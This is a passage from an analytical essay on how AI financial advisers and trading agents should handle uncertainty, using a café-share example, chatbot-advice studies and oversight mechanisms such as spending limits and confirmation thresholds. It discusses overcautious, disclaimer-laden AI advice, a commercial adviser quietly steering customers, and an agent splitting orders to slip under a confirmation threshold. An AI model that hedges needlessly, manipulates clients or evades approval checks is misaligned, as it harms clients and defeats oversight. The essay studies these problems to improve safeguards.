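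The more a client stakes, the more the adviser needs to know about how cautious they are. If someone with £60,000 could stake £50 at the café's odds, their break-even probability would be about 45%, however cautious they were. At £6,000 it would range from 45% to 51%, depending on their caution, and at £50,000 from 45% to 91%. An estimate of 60% is therefore high enough for the adviser to recommend buying to any of these clients at £6,000, but at £50,000 the adviser would first need to know how cautious the client is.

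### Eight steps and what supports them

For a costly decision that is hard to reverse, the adviser can follow eight steps. Nobody has tested them together, and most rest on professional duty or decision theory, not on experiments with clients.

| Step | Main basis | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge the stakes and whether the client could undo the choice | Professional duty | The SEC expects advisers to weigh exit costs and to examine high-risk products more closely |
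| 2. Ask for the fact most likely to change the answer | Experiment | Asking clients about a changed risk answer separated mistakes from real changes of mind |
| 3. Say which side of the client's break-even probability the estimate falls on | Decision theory | A probability can't settle a choice until there is a threshold to compare it with |
| 4. Name the main doubt and its source | Professional duty | UK actuaries must explain the material uncertainties in their work |
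| 5. Give a recommendation that depends on the missing fact | Decision theory | "Not until you have seen the lease" can be better than either "yes" or "no" |
| 6. Say what would change the recommendation | Decision theory | The client then knows what to look for |
| 7. Offer a smaller or reversible first step | Decision theory | A smaller stake lowers the break-even probability, and waiting keeps the choice open |
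| 8. Refer the client to a licensed adviser, and say why | Professional duty | UK law already requires regulated advice before large transfers out of guaranteed pensions |

The experiment behind step 2 used scripted clients, and real clients may answer less clearly. Step 4 also has some experimental support from the tests of hedges on medical questions.

Decision theory can also help the adviser choose which fact to ask for. For a client with £60,000 and logarithmic utility, seeing the lease before deciding is worth as much as a guaranteed £14,900. If the client remembered another £40,000 in savings, buying would be worth only about £500 more to them than refusing, so the adviser should ask about the lease first.

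Few questions need all eight steps. Someone who asks which of two easy-access savings accounts pays more needs the current rates and a link to check them. Someone choosing a fund for monthly contributions needs a recommendation and the recommended fund's main drawback, since they can stop contributing next month.

### Three replies to the same client

Suppose the client writes that they have £60,000 in savings, and asks whether to pay £50,000 for the café share. A confident reply might read:

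> Yes, this looks like a great opportunity. Your £50,000 should be worth £110,000 in five years, a return of about 17% a year, which no savings account will match. Good cafés build loyal customers quickly. I'd buy the share quickly, before somebody else does.

A reply buried in disclaimers might read:

> I'm an AI and can't give financial advice. You could lose money on any investment, and many factors affect a café's performance, including competition, costs and the wider economy. But some people find investing in a small business rewarding. I suggest doing your own research, considering your circumstances and consulting a qualified professional before you decide.

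A reply that follows the procedure might read:

> I wouldn't buy the share yet, because it would take £50,000 of your £60,000 and you would have no way to sell it. When does the café's lease end? I haven't seen the lease, and its end date is the fact most likely to change my answer. I estimate a 60% chance that the share will be worth £110,000 in five years and a 40% chance that you will lose the whole £50,000. With this much of your savings at stake, I'd want at least a 70% chance of success. Nobody can know whether a rival will open nearby, and the 60% already allows for that. If the lease runs for the full five years, the chance rises to about 90% and I'd buy, provided you could manage on £10,000 if the café failed. If the lease is shorter, the chance falls to about 30% and I'd walk away. You could also offer £25,000 for half the share, which would leave you with £35,000 if the café failed,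 but until we know when the lease ends, even that is a close call. Before you pay, I'd want a solicitor to read the lease, because a clause that lets the landlord end it early would change my answer, and I could miss it.

| Line of the third reply | Confident reply | Reply with disclaimers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The stake and the lack of an exit | No mention of either | "You could lose money", with no amount |
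| 2. One question | None | "Consider your circumstances", with no question about them |
| 3. Both outcomes, their chances and the threshold | Only the good outcome, as if it were the forecast | No estimate |
| 4. The main doubt | None | Three general doubts, none of them about the lease |
| 5. A recommendation for each possible lease | "Yes", whatever the lease | No recommendation |
| 6. A smaller stake | Pressure to hurry | No alternative to buying or refusing |
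| 7. A referral with a reason | None | "A qualified professional", with no reason or task |

Everything in the second reply is true, but the client could have written it without help. The problem with the confident reply is that it will often look good afterwards. If the estimate is right, six in ten such cafés will succeed, and their owners will remember that the adviser told them to buy. A company that judged replies by customer satisfaction five years later would find most customers happy and might never hear about the lease.

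The third reply has weaknesses too. It is the longest, and long explanations can make people more confident in an answer without helping them judge it. A client in a hurry could read only lines 1, 2 and 5. The 70% in line 3 is also based on a typical attitude to risk. A very cautious client would need about 91%, so even with a long lease the choice would be too close to call for them. Line 5 includes the condition about living on £10,000 for this reason.

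### What does caution cost?

An adviser that treated every question like the one about the café could do a lot of harm, because much of the money advice people ask for is ordinary and useful. Choukhmane and colleagues estimated how useful a chatbot's advice is by simulating people who follow it for life.

The researchers first asked 1,000 US adults to write three prompts: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest. After quality checks, they kept the prompts from 952 people. Most people gave the model little information. The descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only 34% included a dollar amount.

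The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22, with random pay changes, job losses and market returns. For each year of each life, they took a prompt written by a real person of similar age, income and employment status, replaced its figures with the simulated person's, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A smaller model turned the written advice into amounts to spend, save and invest, and those amounts determined how much money the person had the following year. In one example, a 26-year-old who took home $62,223 and had $24,380 saved received advice that amounted to spending $44,378 and saving the rest.

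Following the advice moved most people closer to what standard economic theory recommends. A third of the survey respondents owned no shares, and more than 20% of every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, almost everyone came to own shares, mainly through diversified funds, and virtually everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30. The proportion of wealth in shares averaged about 65% and declined from around age 45. Taking the advice just once raised share ownership by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

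Several of the faults came from too much caution. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the advice cut their spending by a similar percentage even though they had savings to live on. In the researchers' economic model, which calculates the best choice at each age, spending barely falls after a job loss. In retirement, more than 98% of the withdrawals GPT-5.2 recommended were 4% of savings or less, while almost everyone in the economic model withdraws more. The advice also tended to let portfolios drift with the market, because it covered where to put new savings but seldom told people to rebalance their existing investments.

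A more structured prompt fixed some of this. It listed the person's finances and the economic assumptions, and told the model to act as a professional adviser trained in lifetime planning. Spending then fell less after a job loss and recovered faster, although portfolios still drifted. Adding only the missing figures to people's own prompts changed little, so the improvement seems to have come mainly from the instructions. This matters for step 2, because asking for a fact helps only if the model uses it.

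The advice also varied with who wrote the prompt. Women's prompts led to about $60,000 (4.1%) less wealth at 60, on average, than men's, mainly because the model recommended holding less in shares. Most of this gap in recommendations came from what people wrote, but some came from the model. Adding "I am a woman" to a prompt instead of "I am a man" lowered the recommended holding of diversified share funds by 0.54 percentage points in that year alone. Labels for race had no detectable effect. Prompts from people who had not recently used AI for financial guidance led to about $100,000 (5.7%) less wealth at 60, because the model advised them to save less.

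Holding fewer shares also reduces risk, so lower average wealth isn't always a worse result. But the gender gap shows how a small tilt towards caution adds up. The difference in the percentage held in shares averaged only about three points over a working life.

These are the effects of following the advice. Choukhmane and colleagues did not test whether people would follow it. They also didn't vary how the model expressed uncertainty. The main results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. If these results hold for real savers, an adviser would do more harm than good by hedging "build an emergency fund and buy a diversified fund" so heavily that people ignored it.

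### When neutrality reinforces a mistake

An adviser can also be too cautious about telling clients they are wrong. Mistaken beliefs about money can lead people to sell in a panic or avoid shares altogether. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) reports three experiments on whether chatbots can correct such beliefs.

In the first study, people discussed their most strongly held misconception with a chatbot that the researchers had told to correct it. They also discussed a neutral statement with no right answer. On a scale from −100 to 100, agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more than agreement with the neutral statement, and the change lasted at least 10 days. Most people ended up near neutral rather than rejecting the misconception.

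The second experiment varied the chatbot's instructions. A chatbot told to correct the misconception reduced agreement with it by about 49 points compared with an unrelated task. A chatbot told only to discuss the misconception produced no detectable correction on average, and made some people more certain of their mistake. After this neutral discussion, 27.6% of people had moved at least five points further towards their original view, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task. When Ross and colleagues asked GPT-4o about common misconceptions several times each, it agreed with some of them in one answer and disagreed in the next, so the chatbot may have encouraged some misconceptions during the neutral discussions.

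The third experiment varied how advanced the chatbot's arguments were. Arguments pitched below a person's financial knowledge reduced agreement by about 29 points less than arguments matched to it, and people found them less convincing. More advanced arguments worked about as well as matched ones.

An adviser should therefore express uncertainty only about things that are uncertain. If a client believes that a fund's past returns guarantee its future ones, the adviser should say that this is wrong and explain why, rather than say that there are different views. It also shouldn't assume that a break-even probability is too hard for the client to follow. These experiments measured beliefs, though, and not financial decisions. A chatbot's persuasiveness is also useful only if its facts are right, and Greubel and colleagues' chatbot was just as persuasive when it promoted the worse fund.

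### Objections to stating doubt

People who tire of a hesitant chatbot may turn to a more confident friend, forum or salesperson. Mills warns that consumers who lack trusted help may disengage or rely on unverified services, and the personal hedges in the 2023 medical experiment made people less willing to use the system again. Neither source shows where these people go instead. Suppose a chatbot's users choose correctly 80% of the time, heavy hedging raises that to 84% among those who stay, and those who leave choose correctly only 60% of the time. Hedging would then reduce the overall share of correct choices if it drove away more than one user in six. This is a good reason to hedge selectively, as the procedure does, and to end with a recommendation.

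Delay can cost money too. Someone with £20,000 in an account that pays 1% misses out on about £600 a year in interest by not moving it to one that pays 4%. Mills cites FCA figures showing that 61% of UK adults with at least £10,000 they could invest hold three-quarters or more of it in cash. An adviser would do many of them a disservice by giving them another reason to wait.

The adviser can allow for this in step 1 by asking whether the client could undo a decision *not* to act. A saver who moves money to a better easy-access account can move it back next month, while any unused ISA allowance disappears when the tax year ends. In both cases the adviser should usually recommend acting now. The client can't undo buying the café share, so the case for waiting is much stronger there.

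Mentioning a doubt can also steer the client. In the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2 recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of income, and holding about 2 points less in shares, when a prompt mentioned economic conditions such as inflation or a possible recession. An adviser that dwells on the economy could worry the client, who then repeats the worry in their next question and gets more cautious advice.

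No wording is fully neutral, because leaving out the doubt also steers the client, as the confident reply shows. A reasonable test is whether the adviser gives equal prominence to facts that would favour acting and facts that would count against it. The third café reply passes because line 5 covers both a long lease and a short one.

The commercial objection is harder to answer, because a broker earns nothing from a trade its customer decides not to make. Axios' *Public launches AI-powered brokerage* (2025) reports that almost half of the conversations with an AI research assistant at Public, a US investment platform, led to a transaction within 24 hours. The assistant may not have caused those trades, since people often look up a share they already plan to buy. But Axios also reports that Public hoped its AI features would bring in more users and trades. An assistant that often answered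 "not yet" would work against that goal.

Mills describes how a commercial adviser could exploit this while appearing neutral, for example by discouraging customers from switching or playing down a policy's exclusions. The procedure can't remove the incentive, but it makes the result easier to check. A regulator could give a firm's adviser 100 cases like the café, each with a known break-even probability, and count how often it recommends buying when the client should wait.

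### When nobody reads the caveat

All of this assumes that a person reads the reply before money moves. That assumption is weaker for AI agents, which act as well as advise. The table lists Mills's five levels of autonomy by the human's role, with his examples. The last column shows where an adviser could communicate its uncertainty at each level.

| Human's role | What the AI does, for example | Where uncertainty can go |
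|---|---|---|
| Operator | Summarises a product's terms | A source that the person can check |
| Collaborator | Compares savings products as the person refines the search | A question about the missing fact |
| Consultant | Builds a plan for switching accounts and asks for preferences | A conditional recommendation |
| Approver | Prepares a transfer for the person to approve | The confirmation screen |
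| Observer | Carries out actions within agreed limits and logs them | Limits that the person set in advance |

In the Yonder survey, 36% of UK adults said they would use an AI that reviewed their finances and made recommendations. Fewer said they would use one that acted but asked permission each time (30%) or one that acted by itself towards goals they had set (20%).

US brokers already offer products at the last two levels. In May 2026 Robinhood (2026) let customers connect their own AI agents to a separate trading account, where an agent can use only the money the customer has deposited. Customers are notified after each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. In September Robinhood (2026) said more than 150,000 customers had signed up, and announced agents built into its own app that can trade around the clock. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026)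 reports that customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Customers approve each order by default but will soon be able to let an agent trade without approval from a separate account, according to *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (PYMNTS, 2026).

Public instead has the customer approve a set of rules, which the agent then carries out. Public (2026) gives the example of a customer who types "buy the dip on tech stocks". The agent asks which shares they mean, how big a fall counts as a dip, which account to use, how much to invest and when. It runs nothing until the customer has approved the full plan. These questions are useful for clarifying the instruction, but none of them is about whether the customer can afford a loss. Public makes customers solely responsible for deciding whether a strategy suits them.

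Robinhood also places the risk on the customer. It warns that AI strategies may move quickly and "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time", so an off switch alone is not enough protection. Before an agent acts, its uncertainty has to limit what it is allowed to do.

### From doubts to limits

A spending limit caps the damage from every kind of mistake, including ones nobody anticipated. If the client with £60,000 puts £3,000 into an agent's account and the agent can only buy shares with that money, its orders can lose at most 5% of the client's savings. The right limit depends on the client's capacity for loss, not on the agent's confidence. But a spending limit doesn't restrict what the agent can see. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read the balances, positions and order history in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, although it can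 trade in only one.

With staged orders, the agent buys in parts so that somebody can catch a mistake before the last part. Suppose an agent splits a £12,000 fund investment into four monthly orders of £3,000. If the fund grows by 5% a year, the delay costs about £75 in missed growth. If the agent has picked the wrong fund and the client would lose 20% on it, catching the mistake after the first order reduces the loss from £2,400 to £600. Staging is worth the delay if the chance of such a mistake is more than about 4%, provided the client checks the first order.

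A cooling-off period gives the client time to cancel an order before it becomes final. The 24-hour wait that UK rules impose on some first-time investors works similarly. Cooling-off periods suit pension transfers and shares in a café, where a few days rarely matter, but they work badly for ordinary share trading because the price may have moved by the next day.

A confirmation threshold is the value above which an agent must ask before it acts. The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* describes one on Robinhood's virtual credit card for agents, which customers can set to require approval for every purchase or only for those above a chosen amount. The choice of amount can follow from a short calculation. Asking is worthwhile when the loss that a check is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the check, which gives a threshold of

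$$V^* = \frac{c}{q\,r\,L}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the client's time, $q$ is the chance that the order is a mistake, $r$ is the chance that the client notices a mistake, and $L$ is the share of the money that a mistaken order would lose. Suppose a check takes two minutes, which the client values at £1, and catches 80% of mistakes.

| Type of order | Threshold if 2% of orders are mistakes | Threshold if 10% are mistakes |
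|---|---|---|
| A fund that the client can sell again at a 2% loss | £3,125 | £625 |
| A payment that nobody can reverse | £62.50 | £12.50 |

The threshold for an irreversible payment should be one-fiftieth of the threshold for the fund purchase. A single limit, such as £500, would interrupt the client over harmless fund orders but let through unrecoverable payments of several hundred pounds. If the agent thinks an order is five times as likely to be wrong, the threshold should also be one-fifth as high.

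Mills notes that human oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded or rely too readily on what the AI tells them, so asking the client about every payment can protect them less than asking only about large ones. Suppose an agent makes 100 irreversible payments of £20 and one of £2,000 in a month, and each has a 2% chance of being a mistake. If the agent asks only about the large payment and the client catches 80% of mistakes, the check prevents an expected loss of £32. If it asks about all 101 and the client, tired of approving payments, catches only 20%, the checks prevent an expected loss of £16.

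People may also reject good orders. Choukhmane and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Moss, Wegner and Zechman, which found that investors who intervened more in an AI adviser's decisions had worse returns for the risk they took. Those investors may have been worse at investing, so the study doesn't show that intervening caused the difference. Still, a confirmation screen should help the client judge the order, and a preview of its price and size does little to help. The screen could also use two lines to show how much of the client's money is at stake and the agent's main doubt (steps 1 and 4 of the procedure).

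An agent could avoid the threshold by splitting one order into several, so it should apply to the total over a day or a week. The threshold also depends on $q$, and models' stated confidence only partly matches their accuracy, so a firm should estimate $q$ from the agent's past orders and keep a fixed limit in case the estimate is wrong. The formula also counts only average losses, which is reasonable for a £60 payment but not for most of somebody's savings. However sure an agent is, it should never buy the café share on standing instructions and should stop and ask to see the lease.
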